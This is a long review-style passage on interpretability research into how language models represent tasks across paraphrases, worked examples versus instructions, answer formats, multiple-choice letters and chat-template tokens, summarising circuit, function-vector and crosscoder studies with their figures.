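Single prompts make the usual faithfulness score unstable. For one multiple-choice question, the full model scored −0.04, the corrupted prompt −0.16 and the circuit 0.10. The usual formula gives a faithfulness of about 2.15, because the circuit overshot the model by more than the small difference between the two prompts. Wu and Barez instead use normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF):

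NDF = 1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(G′)|, 1)

Here m(G) is the full model's score on the prompt, m(C) is the circuit's score, and m(G′) is the full model's score on the corrupted prompt. NDF is 1 when the circuit's score matches the model's. It is 0 when the two scores differ by at least as much as the corruption changes the model's score, so the circuit above gets 0.

Finding a good circuit from one prompt is also hard. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits of 1,000 edges found on single prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a circuit of the same size found on the whole dataset recovered about 65%. Wu and Barez attribute this to noisy gradients and to scoring each edge separately, which doesn't account for how edges work together.

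To solve this, they find one circuit on the original prompt and one on each of nine paraphrases, test all ten on the original, and keep the most faithful. For multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, GPT-4o reworded each question and left the answer options unchanged. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the best of the ten circuits reached an average NDF of about 0.6 with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the total). Circuits found only on the original question needed about 200,000 edges to match that score.

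Choosing the best of ten circuits would raise the score even if they were random, but not by enough to explain the result. On astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. A circuit found on one wording of a question can therefore account for much of the model's behavior on another, but the best-of-ten score doesn't show how often this happens, since one good paraphrase is enough to produce a high score.

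The original question's circuit often did worse than one found from a paraphrase, so when a circuit fails to transfer between two single prompts, the cause may only be a poor search. This is another reason to be careful with the agreement example above, where the parent prompt's own circuit scored only 0.072, compared with 0.120 for the full model. Adding random noise to the original question's edge scores and keeping the best result also produced some small, faithful circuits for the astronomy questions, though paraphrases worked better. So part of the benefit of paraphrasing seems to come from having more attempts at choosing the edges.

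Wu and Barez also checked whether circuits for different prompts share a core. They compared seven 500-edge circuits in GPT-2 small: one averaged over 1,000 IOI prompts, one from a single original prompt, and five from what they call its paraphrases. All seven shared 66 edges, whereas random circuits of that size would almost never share even one. Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one from the original prompt, which suggests the search missed them there.

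These "paraphrases" were other IOI prompts with different names, places or sentence frames, so the 66 edges are better evidence of a core shared across the task than of one shared across rewordings of a single question. The comparison doesn't include circuits for an unrelated task, so it can't rule out that GPT-2 small uses some of these edges for almost any text. Wu and Barez didn't repeat this analysis on the reworded MMLU questions, where a shared core would be stronger evidence about paraphrasing.

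In another experiment, Wu and Barez took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly favoured "he" or "she" in line with a stereotype. For each prompt, they found one circuit on the original wording and one on each of nine paraphrases, then turned off gender-related features in the most and least faithful of these ten circuits. This reduced the difference between the two pronouns' logits by 0.81 with the most faithful circuit and 0.23 with the least faithful. The wording used to find a circuit therefore affected how well it worked for steering, and faithfulness on the target prompt helped to identify the better circuit. Even with the most faithful circuits, the gap between the two pronouns' probabilities shrank by only 0.063, from 0.542.

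## Worked examples versus instructions in the prompt

Replacing an instruction with examples changes a prompt more than rewording the instruction does. To get a model to answer "dark" with "light", someone can write "Give the opposite of each word", or list pairs such as hot and cold, up and down, and leave the last pair unfinished. Researchers call a prompt with examples few-shot and one without them zero-shot. The two prompts may share only their final word, which makes it hard to compare the circuits the model uses for them position by position. Much of the research comparing them therefore looks for a vector inside the model that represents the task.

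### Extracting a function vector from examples

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found such vectors by combining the outputs of a few attention heads. For antonyms in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers of 16 heads, the method works like this:

1. Collect few-shot prompts that end with an unanswered word ("hot: cold, up: down, dark:") and that the model completes correctly.
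2. For each head a, average its output at the final token over these prompts. Call the average ā.
3. Shuffle the answers ("hot: down, up: cold, dark:") so that the examples no longer show the task. Run the model on the shuffled prompt with one head's output replaced by ā, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes:

   effect(a) = P("light" | shuffled prompt, a := ā) − P("light" | shuffled prompt)

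4. Average each head's effect over many prompts and tasks, and keep the ten heads with the largest effects. Call this set A.
5. Add up the antonym averages of those heads. The sum is the function vector:

   v = Σ ā, over the heads a in A

6. Give the model a new word with no examples, and add v to the residual stream at the final token after layer 9.

The same ten heads serve every task, but their average outputs differ, so each task has its own vector. Across six tasks, adding each task's vector raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. These figures cover only words that the model gets right when the prompt contains ten examples.

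The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of x, I usually", GPT-J produced the opposite of x 0% of the time without the vector and 61.1% with it. With the vector, it produced the opposite 52.7% of the time even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". Zero-shot accuracy with the vector still varied a lot between prompt layouts, averaging 40.0% on 20 other layouts for word pairs, compared with 57.5% on the original layout.

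Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a simpler method. They copied the whole residual stream at one middle layer from the last token of a few-shot prompt into a prompt without examples. The few-shot prompt ended in an unrelated word, so the copied vector couldn't contain the answer. Models given the vector kept 80% to 90% of their few-shot accuracy, compared with only 10% to 20% for models with neither examples nor a vector.

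A task vector can also override the examples in a prompt. When the examples showed the "next letter" task but the vector came from the "convert to uppercase" task, the model gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. With two other pairs of conflicting tasks, it followed the vector 78% and 95% of the time.

### Function vectors from instructions

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended Todd and colleagues' method to instructions. They asked a large Llama model to write instructions for about 50 simple tasks and kept the five that worked best for each task. Because an instruction has no answers to shuffle, they made uninformative prompts by replacing it with Wikipedia text, text sampled from the model, or an instruction for a different task. They averaged each head's effect across the three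 kinds of prompt and kept the top 20 heads.

Adding the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts with neither examples nor instructions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The vectors worked better in instruction-tuned models than in base models. They did poorly on prompts with shuffled examples, where vectors from examples did well.

The top 20 heads for worked examples and the top 20 for instructions had seven heads in common in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models. Two random lists would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is small but larger than chance. Changing the length of the instructions or the type of uninformative text made little difference to the top instruction heads, which suggests that the low overlap isn't mainly due to an unstable search for heads.

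But the difference may come partly from the uninformative prompts used as baselines. The baseline for examples, shuffled antonym pairs, still shows that the answer should be a single word and probably an adjective, while the baseline for instructions, Wikipedia text, shows neither. The search on instructions could therefore pick out heads that supply this information, and the search on examples would miss them because the shuffled prompt already contains it. Using unrelated text as the baseline for both would make the comparison fairer.

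Even in the shared heads, average outputs were more similar between short and long instructions than between instructions and examples. The similarity between instructions and examples was higher in later layers, so their representations may become more similar as processing continues.

Davidson and colleagues also built function vectors by selecting heads using one kind of prompt and taking those heads' average outputs from the other. Both kinds of mixed vector worked less well than the ordinary vectors. But in most comparisons, instruction heads with outputs recorded on examples did better than example heads with outputs recorded on instructions. Unrelated heads gave no improvement. The heads important for instructions seem to contribute more when the prompt contains examples than the heads important for examples do when it contains an instruction.

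Adding both vectors usually raised accuracy more than adding either one alone. Davidson and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the vectors carry complementary information. This is weaker evidence than the difference in heads, because adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models and tests. At least part of the gain comes from a stronger push in a useful direction.

### How examples add up

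The heads may differ partly because examples contain answers and instructions don't. GPT-J's top ten heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, and an instruction such as "Give the opposite of each word" contains no answers for them to attend to.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured what each example contributes. They blocked attention so that the final token could read only one example and the new word, and recorded the function vector that resulted. Repeating this for each of n examples gives vectors v₁ to vₙ, and the vector for the full prompt is close to a weighted sum of them:

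v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights depend on an example's place in the list and stay the same across a batch of prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the weighted sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the true vector, and injecting the sum recovered most of the true vector's effect on accuracy.

The examples still influence one another. The pair "Paris: Paris" could show either capitalising a word or copying it, whereas "paris: Paris" rules out copying. The attention heads that form the function vector attend more to examples that rule out copying, and this preference is stronger when information can pass from earlier examples to later ones. Wang and colleagues let that information affect either only where the heads attend or only what they retrieve from there. Letting it affect where the heads attend helped more consistently.

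Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, tested where task information is located before it reaches the final token. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of one task and tried to switch it to a second task by copying in activations from that task's prompts. Replacing the activation at the last token of the examples did not switch the task at any of the 28 layers. Neither did replacing it at the first token of the new word. Replacing the activations at all the example answers at once, in layer 8, switched the model from repeating a word to writing it in capitals 94% of the time. Replacing only the example inputs had no effect.

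Hendel and colleagues switched tasks by changing a single position, but this doesn't contradict Cheng and Zhang's result, because that position was the final token, which Cheng and Zhang don't report testing. Both results are consistent with the information starting out spread over the answers and the heads then gathering it at the end of the prompt.

The 94% is also far above the average. Across all 56 pairs of tasks, replacing the answer activations worked 16.7% of the time on average, and only seven pairs reached 50%. The method mostly worked between tasks with answers of similar form, and it failed between two versions of the capitals task that differed only in a final full stop. The answer activations therefore seem to contain a good deal of information about the form of the answer as well as the operation.

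A single vector can't represent every task a model can learn from examples. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an injected task vector acts like one example blended from all the originals. In a simplified transformer, one example gives the model a rank-one matrix W, whose outputs all lie along one direction. If W maps x to y and y back to x, both are outputs of W, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c must be 1 or −1, and the only two-way tasks W can perform are copying and negation.

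Llama-7B behaved much as this predicts. When the examples swapped the case of letters in both directions, the model was right 100% of the time with the examples and 55% with the task vector. Antonyms were an exception, at 83% with the examples and 73% with the task vector, possibly because the model represents opposites as near negations of each other. Antonyms are therefore an unusually favourable task for showing that one vector can replace a list of examples.

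### Examples that change how a model uses other text

Examples can also affect how a model uses information elsewhere in the prompt. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, placed fruits on a grid and showed models a random walk across it as a list of fruit names. A few pairs of fruits then illustrated a two-step move, and the model had to make the same move from a new fruit. Models did poorly on one such problem alone but better after seeing solved problems of the same kind, even though the fruits were in different places each time. With 32 solved problems, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy.

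A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could tell which fruits were neighbours about equally well with and without solved problems in the prompt. The solved problems therefore didn't give the models a better map of the grid, but they did change its location in activation space. Probes trained on prompts with solved problems failed on prompts without any. The average shift was nearly orthogonal to the directions that encoded the map, and in Qwen3-4B-Base it was also nearly orthogonal to the task vector.

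The right angles are weak evidence by themselves, because Qwen3-4B-Base has 2,560 dimensions and two random directions in a space that large are usually within about two degrees of perpendicular. The probes' failure is better evidence that the map changed.

To test whether the models used the map, Matsutani and colleagues removed the directions that encoded it and compared the damage with that from removing random directions. They tested three Qwen3 models on five kinds of grid, for 15 cases in total. In all 15, removing the map did more damage relative to random removal when the prompt contained 16 solved problems than when it contained none, and the difference was significant in 12. But most of this change came from random removal doing less damage, which happened in all 15 cases, while the damage from removing the map rose in only eight. The solved problems therefore seem to make the models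 depend more on the map relative to other information, but not necessarily more overall.

Part of the improvement also came from a shortcut, eliminating wrong answers. On the 4×4 grid, the pairs and the new fruit rule out 13 of the 16 possible answers, and models got better at picking one of the remaining three. They also picked the correct one of those three more often than they would by chance, so elimination doesn't explain the whole gain.

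### Circuits for instructed and few-shot prompts

Function vectors represent which task to do, but a model also has to carry it out. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig et al., 2024) compared whole circuits for prompts with worked examples and prompts with instructions. The method gives every edge a number between 0 and 1. At 1, the edge carries its normal activation. At 0, it carries the activation from a corrupted prompt, and in between it carries a blend. Training adjusts the numbers to keep the output close to the full model's while using as few edges as possible. The method then rounds each number to 0 or 1.

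They applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small, on Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True) is". One circuit came from prompts with an instruction and the other from prompts with three examples:

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy on instructed prompts | Accuracy on few-shot prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
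| Found on instructed prompts | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found on few-shot prompts | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The shared edges make up 62.7% of the smaller circuit, and the Jaccard overlap is 0.35. The maximum possible overlap for circuits of these sizes is 0.71, and random ones would share less than one edge on average. Bhaskar and colleagues compared only one circuit of each kind, so it's unclear how much of the difference would also appear between repeated runs of the same search.

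The few-shot circuit transferred better to instructed prompts than the instructed circuit did to few-shot prompts. It came within 3.5 points of the instructed circuit on instructed prompts, while the instructed circuit fell 12.75 points short of the few-shot circuit on few-shot prompts. The few-shot circuit has 41% more edges, which may account for some of the difference. It may also contain edges for reading the examples, which wouldn't be needed on an instructed prompt.

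The shared edges alone account for much of the model's performance. If chance accuracy is 50%, they retain about 70% of the full model's above-chance accuracy on instructed prompts and 46% on few-shot prompts.

### Which parts are common

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism explains much of the performance under both kinds of prompt, while Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two elicit different, partly overlapping mechanisms. Their different tasks may explain much of the disagreement. A Boolean expression already specifies the operations to perform, so most of the circuit probably evaluates the expression, whichever prompt comes before it. Given the word "dark", the model has to determine from the prompt whether to produce an antonym, a translation or a plural, and function vectors capture how it does so.

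On this reading, worked examples and instructions share the computation that carries out the task. The shared Boolean edges are the most direct evidence. Function vectors from examples and from instructions also both work when added about a third of the way through the model, so the later layers can start the right operation from either one. This doesn't prove that those layers then follow the same steps in both cases.

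The model identifies a task differently from examples than from instructions. It uses mostly different attention heads for the two, and the heads it uses for both carry somewhat different information. When the prompt contains examples, the information about the task comes largely from their answers. A monitor that checks for a task's few-shot function vector could therefore miss the task when a user gives an instruction instead of examples.

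This division between identifying a task and carrying it out still needs a direct test. One could repeat the edge-pruning comparison on antonyms, where the input alone doesn't reveal the task. If the division is right, the instructed and few-shot circuits should differ mostly in the edges leading to the function vector and overlap much more in the edges after it.

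## Changing the requested answer format

The same question can be asked with a different answer format, such as a number instead of a yes or no. Feldhus and colleagues gave Gemma-3-12B two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. The model answered 3 when asked to rate their similarity from 1 to 5, but "No" when asked whether they were similar.

The answers 3 and "No" could come from a single judgement if the model counts only a 4 or 5 as "similar". Or the yes-or-no format may have changed how the model judged the sentences. Feldhus and colleagues argue that the model computes one stable judgement, and that format-specific parts near the output turn it into a number or a word, sometimes unreliably.

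### Separate circuits for ratings and labels

They tested this in five models on five kinds of judgement: the three from their rewording experiments (acceptability, similarity and inference), how positive a Yelp review is, and how helpful a chatbot's response is. They put two items with opposite labels in each prompt, such as a pair of similar sentences and a pair of dissimilar ones, so the circuit should reflect the judgement rather than the wording around it.

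The quantity they traced is the expected rating, which weights each rating r by its probability:

E = Σ r × P(r)

If a model gives 10% probability to a rating of 2, 50% to 3 and 40% to 4, the expected rating is 3.3, although the model would output 3. The expected rating therefore reflects changes in these probabilities that are too small to alter the answer.

Position-aware edge attribution estimates how much each edge contributes to the difference in expected rating between the two items. For a sender S and a receiver R at the same token, the score is

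score = m × (S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R

where ∇R is the gradient of the expected rating at the receiver. The factor m is +1 if the clean item has the higher expected rating and −1 if it has the lower one. Half the pairs go each way, so without m their scores would tend to cancel. For edges between tokens, the sender is what an attention head can copy from the earlier token, and the formula also multiplies by the attention weight. This lets the method follow comparisons between sentences in different parts of the prompt.

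Feldhus and colleagues checked the rating circuits by restoring the highest-scoring edges in the corrupted run. In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, restoring 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating. In Gemma-3-12B, restoring edges recovered almost none of the difference on Yelp and helpfulness. In Llama-3.1-8B, recovery was slower on inference and never exceeded about 40% on Yelp.

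They then traced a second circuit for each dataset with a prompt that asks for a label, such as "Is this sentence grammatically acceptable?" What the two circuits have in common is the shared evaluator, and the rest forms the format-specific branches. For acceptability in Gemma-3-12B, they report 17 attention heads, of which three are shared, nine belong only to the rating circuit and five only to the classification circuit. (Their appendix lists seven classification heads, which would make 19.)

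The depth of these heads suggests that processing for the different formats splits before the end. The three shared heads, 45.3, 46.12 and 47.7, are in the last three layers, while most of the format-specific heads come earlier, some as early as layer 6. The shared evaluator also contains MLP blocks in earlier layers, which may carry the judgement. But from layer 25 onwards, some transcoder features that respond to digits were active on every acceptability rating prompt, whatever the rating, so the model had apparently begun preparing to output a number about halfway through its layers.

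Which heads the two formats share also depends on the task. For similarity, the rating and classification circuits share ten heads, including 20.9, which belongs only to the rating branch for acceptability. The best structural evidence for a late split is that the overlap between the rating and classification circuits for similarity, relative to the overlap between pairs of rating circuits, was lowest in the final layers.

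### Removing the shared evaluator

To see whether the shared evaluator is specific to judgement, Feldhus and colleagues set its outputs to zero and tested each model on knowledge questions. As a control, they removed equally many random heads and MLP blocks. The results for multiple-choice questions on clinical knowledge were:

| Model | Intact | Shared evaluator removed | Random components removed |
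|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 82% | 80% |

Feldhus and colleagues call every model except Gemma-3-12B modular, because removing the shared evaluator generally damaged knowledge less than removing random components. The two smallest models could pass this test easily, because random removal left their accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. Removing the evaluator also cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at completing factual statements from 44.7% to 4.7%, about as low as the 3.4% after random removal.

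In Gemma-3-12B, judgement and knowledge are entangled. Removing only the three shared heads reduced accuracy on the clinical questions to 63%, while removing three random heads had no effect. Removing the shared heads did not affect the completion of factual statements, so they may help the model compare candidate answers rather than retrieve facts. Removing the shared MLP blocks as well reduced factual completion from 60.3% to 49.7%, compared with 62.9% after random removal. Gemma-3-27B showed a similar loss, from 59.3% to 46.3%, despite being classed as modular.

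The evidence that judgement itself depends on the shared evaluator comes from a different intervention. Feldhus and colleagues replaced the activations on the evaluator's edges with values from the item with the opposite label, and the models' judgements collapsed. Unlike zeros, those values push the models towards the opposite answer, so the damage to judgement is not directly comparable to the damage to knowledge.

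### Moving a judgement from one format to another

If the evaluator represents a judgement in the same way for every format, its activations on a rating prompt should also work in a classification prompt. Feldhus and colleagues saved these activations when the expected rating was above 4, then inserted them into a classification prompt that the model would otherwise answer negatively. The table shows how often the answer changed to "Yes" or "Entailment":

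| Judgement | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | 100%* | 91.7%* | 25.0%* | 14.9% | 0% |
| Inference | 99.1% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Similarity | 100% | 5.1% | – | 50.0% | 96.8% |
| Yelp | 66.4% | 31.2% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Helpfulness | 100% | 41.2% | 22.2%* | 7.7%* | 5.3%* |

\* 26 pairs or fewer

The transfer worked very well in Qwen2.5-7B. On similarity, the average probability of "Yes" rose from 1.6% to 85.6%, and the model never answered "5", so the inserted activations didn't make it answer in the rating format. But Feldhus and colleagues transferred only high ratings, so the results would look the same if activations from any rating prompt pushed the model towards "Yes". Inserting activations from low ratings would test this.

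In the other four models, the transfer changed more than half of the answers in only two of 19 combinations, one of which had 12 pairs. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the format-specific branches. They point out that inference has three competing labels, and that in a logit-lens analysis of Gemma-3-27B, probability was spread across all three. The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because the transfer also failed in Gemma-3-27B on acceptability and Yelp, which have two labels, and succeeded in Qwen2.5-7B on inference. Feldhus and colleagues acknowledge that a failed transfer could also mean that the evaluator's activations are specific to the format.

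Their steering experiments support that second possibility. They averaged the difference between positively and negatively judged items at the shared components, then added the resulting direction to other prompts. A direction from acceptability ratings raised the average inference rating in all five models, from between 2.75 and 3.36 to between 4.21 and 4.98. A direction from yes-or-no similarity prompts raised the average similarity rating by at most 0.43 in any model, and in Qwen2.5-7B it lowered the average from 2.86 to 2.08.

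This may be because the shared components represent a judgement differently when the model has to answer yes or no. That explanation is more likely than Feldhus and colleagues' interpretation that the rating branch fails to use a yes-or-no judgement, because both experiments rely on a rating branch, and rating branches readily used a direction from a different task. Similarly, the model still used head 9.9 in the indirect object task when the signals reaching that head changed.

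Transferring whole activation patterns from confident "Yes" answers into rating prompts raised the expected rating on most pairs in about three quarters of the combinations of task and model, but the answer itself rarely reached 4 or 5. The exceptions were helpfulness in Llama-3.1-8B, where the answer reached 4 or 5 on 58% of pairs, and similarity in Gemma-3-12B, where it did on 38%. On acceptability in Qwen2.5-7B, inserting a positive judgement lowered the expected rating from 2.29 to 1.65, which is hard to explain if the judgement has the same form in both formats.

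### Choosing an option and finding its letter

Multiple-choice questions also separate a judgement from its output, because the model has to find the right option and then produce its letter. Lieberum and colleagues (2023) identified attention heads in DeepMind's Chinchilla that attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues moved activations between prompts that had the right answer under different letters. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the output of layer 24 at the last token determined the letter. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the model first favoured A, B, C or D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only at layer 29.

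In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for the choice earlier in the prompt. They trained linear probes to identify the winning option in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then shuffled the letters while leaving the options in order. At the line break after the last option, probes on the middle layers could still identify the winning option's position but not its new letter. Just before the answer, probes on the late layers could identify the letter but no longer the position. This suggests that the models choose an option first and determine its letter later.

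Wong and colleagues tested the probes' directions causally by copying the activations along them from one prompt to another. This had almost no effect at the line break but a large effect at the last token before the answer, so the early information is readable but may not control the answer in that form. They also copied a simpler signal, for whether an option is correct, from the end of each option. In Llama, when the correct letter had changed, matching options by letter restored 87% of the difference in the answer's logit, while matching them by content restored none of it. The letters therefore already matter while the model is reading the options.

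Errors in choosing an option can also arise before the output layers. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied questions that models answer correctly until someone adds a persuasive passage for a wrong option. In Llama-3, head 17.24 copies whichever option it attends to. The passage changes a one-dimensional feature at the option tokens, which redirects the head's attention to the wrong option. Earlier heads write this feature based on keywords in the passage. The answer format stays the same in these experiments, so they don't explain format inconsistency.

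*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) compared models' answers with those of linear probes trained to find the correct option. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the probes were about 20 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On science and maths questions from MMLU, the advantage was only 0.2 points. A probe trained on correct answers can also learn patterns in the dataset, so the gap may overstate the models' knowledge. For example, "undetermined" is correct about half the time in BBQ, a test of social bias, so a probe could learn to choose it more often regardless of the question.

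Park and colleagues also adjusted the models' activations to agree with the probes, which raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%. The adjustment worked at intermediate layers, along directions 65° to 70° away from those that directly set the scores of the answer symbols. A similar adjustment raised Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA only from 41.7% to 44.2% when the prompt contained no options. Most of the benefit may therefore be specific to multiple choice, even though the adjustment happens well before the model produces a letter.

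### Testing whether only the output step differs

If the format affects only the output step, a model should work out the same answer whether or not it sees answer options, and sometimes it does. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on 670 problems, once with four options and once with a request for code that computes the answer. When the code's result was far off, the model's multiple-choice response often contained the same wrong value, and the model then picked the nearest option. The calculation was the same in both formats, but picking the nearest option could still give the right answer.

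In other cases the options change the judgement itself. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of audio models, 19% of answers were correct only in multiple choice and 6% only when the models answered freely. Guessing and elimination can explain some of the 19%, but not the 6%. On one summarisation question, all five models were right when they answered freely, but four chose a more dramatic wrong option when they saw the options.

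*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) proposes a way to separate these cases for questions about videos. The model first answers without options, and a second step only matches that answer to the closest option. If accuracy is still lower than in ordinary multiple choice, seeing the options must have helped the model solve the problem.

One could first compare a model's ratings with its yes-or-no answers, without access to its internals, by sorting the items by expected rating and checking whether a single cutoff separates the "Yes" answers from the "No" answers. If it does, the cutoff's position is enough to explain cases like the boy at the lake. If the model answers "No" to some items that it rates 4 and "Yes" to others that it rates 2, its judgment of which items are better depends on the format.

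Feldhus and colleagues didn't restrict their transfer experiments to items where the model's rating and yes-or-no answer disagree, so they haven't directly tested where the inconsistency starts. One could test this by taking an item that the model rates highly but answers "No" to, and inserting the shared evaluator's activations from the rating prompt into the yes-or-no prompt for that item. If only the output step differs between formats, the evaluator encodes the same judgement in both prompts, and the answer should stay "No". If the answer changes to "Yes", while activations from low-rated items leave "No" answers unchanged, the evaluator encoded a different judgement in each format, so the inconsistency doesn't arise only in the output step. Qwen2.5-7B is the best model for this test, because an unchanged answer is weak evidence in a model that rarely responds to the transfer.

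## What chat template tokens do inside the model

A chat template adds tokens around a user's request without changing the request itself, whereas changing the answer format alters what the user asks for. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, can take a question exactly as typed, but a chat model has learned from conversations, so software first formats the question as a conversation. With open models, a small script stored with the tokenizer usually does this, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

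The table shows how one of Google's Gemma 2 models would receive the question "Is ice cold?" with and without the template, assuming each word is one token.

| Position | Plain text | With the chat template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beginning-of-text marker | Beginning-of-text marker |
| 2 | Is | Marker that opens a turn |
| 3 | ice | The word "user" |
| 4 | cold | Line break |
| 5 | ? | Is |
| 6 | | ice |
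| 7 | | cold |
| 8 | | ? |
| 9 | | Marker that closes a turn |
| 10 | | Line break |
| 11 | | Marker that opens a turn |
| 12 | | The word "model" |
| 13 | | Line break |

The tokens before the question identify the speaker. Those after it close the user's turn and open the assistant's, which Gemma labels "model". The reply starts at position 14, so the model predicts the first word at a line break instead of at the question mark.

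Other model families use different markers, and some templates also add text. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints the templates for LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Dream's template inserts a default system message (an instruction placed before the conversation) describing the model as a helpful assistant, and LLaDA's doesn't. The maths prompts in the same study begin the assistant's turn with a tag that starts the reasoning, while the coding prompts leave the turn empty, so prompts for the same model can end in different tokens depending on the task.

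### Why information could collect there

Attention heads can attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so the "Is" at position 5 can't reflect the words that follow it, while the closing marker at position 9 can reflect the whole question. The question mark can also reflect the whole question, but other messages end in a full stop or a word. The closing marker is the same in every conversation, so attention heads can learn to attend to it regardless of the message's content.

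Predicting the next token also takes little computation at positions 9 to 12, because each is always followed by the same token, whatever the question. The model could use the spare capacity to store a summary of the message, which every token of the reply could then attend to.

Template tokens are a convenient place for a summary, but the model does not necessarily use the information stored there. In the multiple-choice experiments, Wong and colleagues could read the winning option from the line break after the last option, but changing the information there had almost no effect on the answer.

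### Features that seem to exist only in the chat model

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024. It learns one dictionary of features for both models:

1. Run both models on the same text and record the residual stream at the same token and layer (here layer 13 of 26).
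2. An encoder reads both vectors and gives each feature j a single activation fⱼ, which the two models share.
3. A decoder has two directions for each feature, one per model, and uses them to reconstruct both vectors:

   h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + b_base

   h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + b_chat

The b terms are constants. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct the base model's activations, training should shrink its base direction towards zero. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only when its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

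The original kind of crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features out of 73,728, but most of them were also present in the base model. The error comes from the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. For each feature, this penalty is

fⱼ × (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

If a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty on its base direction can outweigh the gain in accuracy, in which case training sets that direction to zero. The concept then becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

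The penalty can also split a shared concept into two features. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and both its directions have length 1. Its penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that always fire together would give the same reconstruction with the same penalty, 1 + 1 = 2, so training can produce either solution. If it produces the pair, the chat-only feature looks as if chat training had created it.

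To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues found the scale β at which each feature's chat direction best explained each model's activations. The ratio β_base/β_chat is near 0 for a feature absent from the base model and near 1 for one equally present in both models. It was above 0.6 for 2,132 of the 3,176 features.

The correction, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, about 100 per token on average. In the example above, the shared feature takes up one of these places and the pair takes up two, so training now favours the shared feature. The corrected crosscoder found 134 chat-only features, only one of which had a ratio above 0.6. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the false cases from 1,210 of 2,442 to 13 of 97. The method still can't tell whether a genuine chat-only feature is a new concept or an old one that the chat model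 uses in new contexts.

Of the 134 chat-only features in Gemma, 40% fire mainly on template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. Some of these features reflect the content of the message. One responds to questions about feelings and personal experience. When a user asks the model when it was scared, this feature is active on the marker that closes the user's turn and on the line break after it. Those two tokens are the same after every message, so differences in the feature's activation must come from the question.

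The 40% amounts to about 54 features, and the crosscoder may favour features of this kind. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, from the same group, points out that a shared feature improves the reconstruction of both models, so a chat-only feature has to be unusually useful to be learned. This favours frequent patterns, and template tokens occur in every conversation. An autoencoder trained directly on the differences between the two models' activations accounted for 88% of the difference in their behaviour, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. Template features could make up a different share of that autoencoder's features.

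### Inserting chat activations at template positions

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the activations at template tokens affect the chat model's replies. They ran 512 templated conversations through both models, replaced the chat model's layer-13 activations with the base model's everywhere except at template tokens, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones (0 if they are identical).

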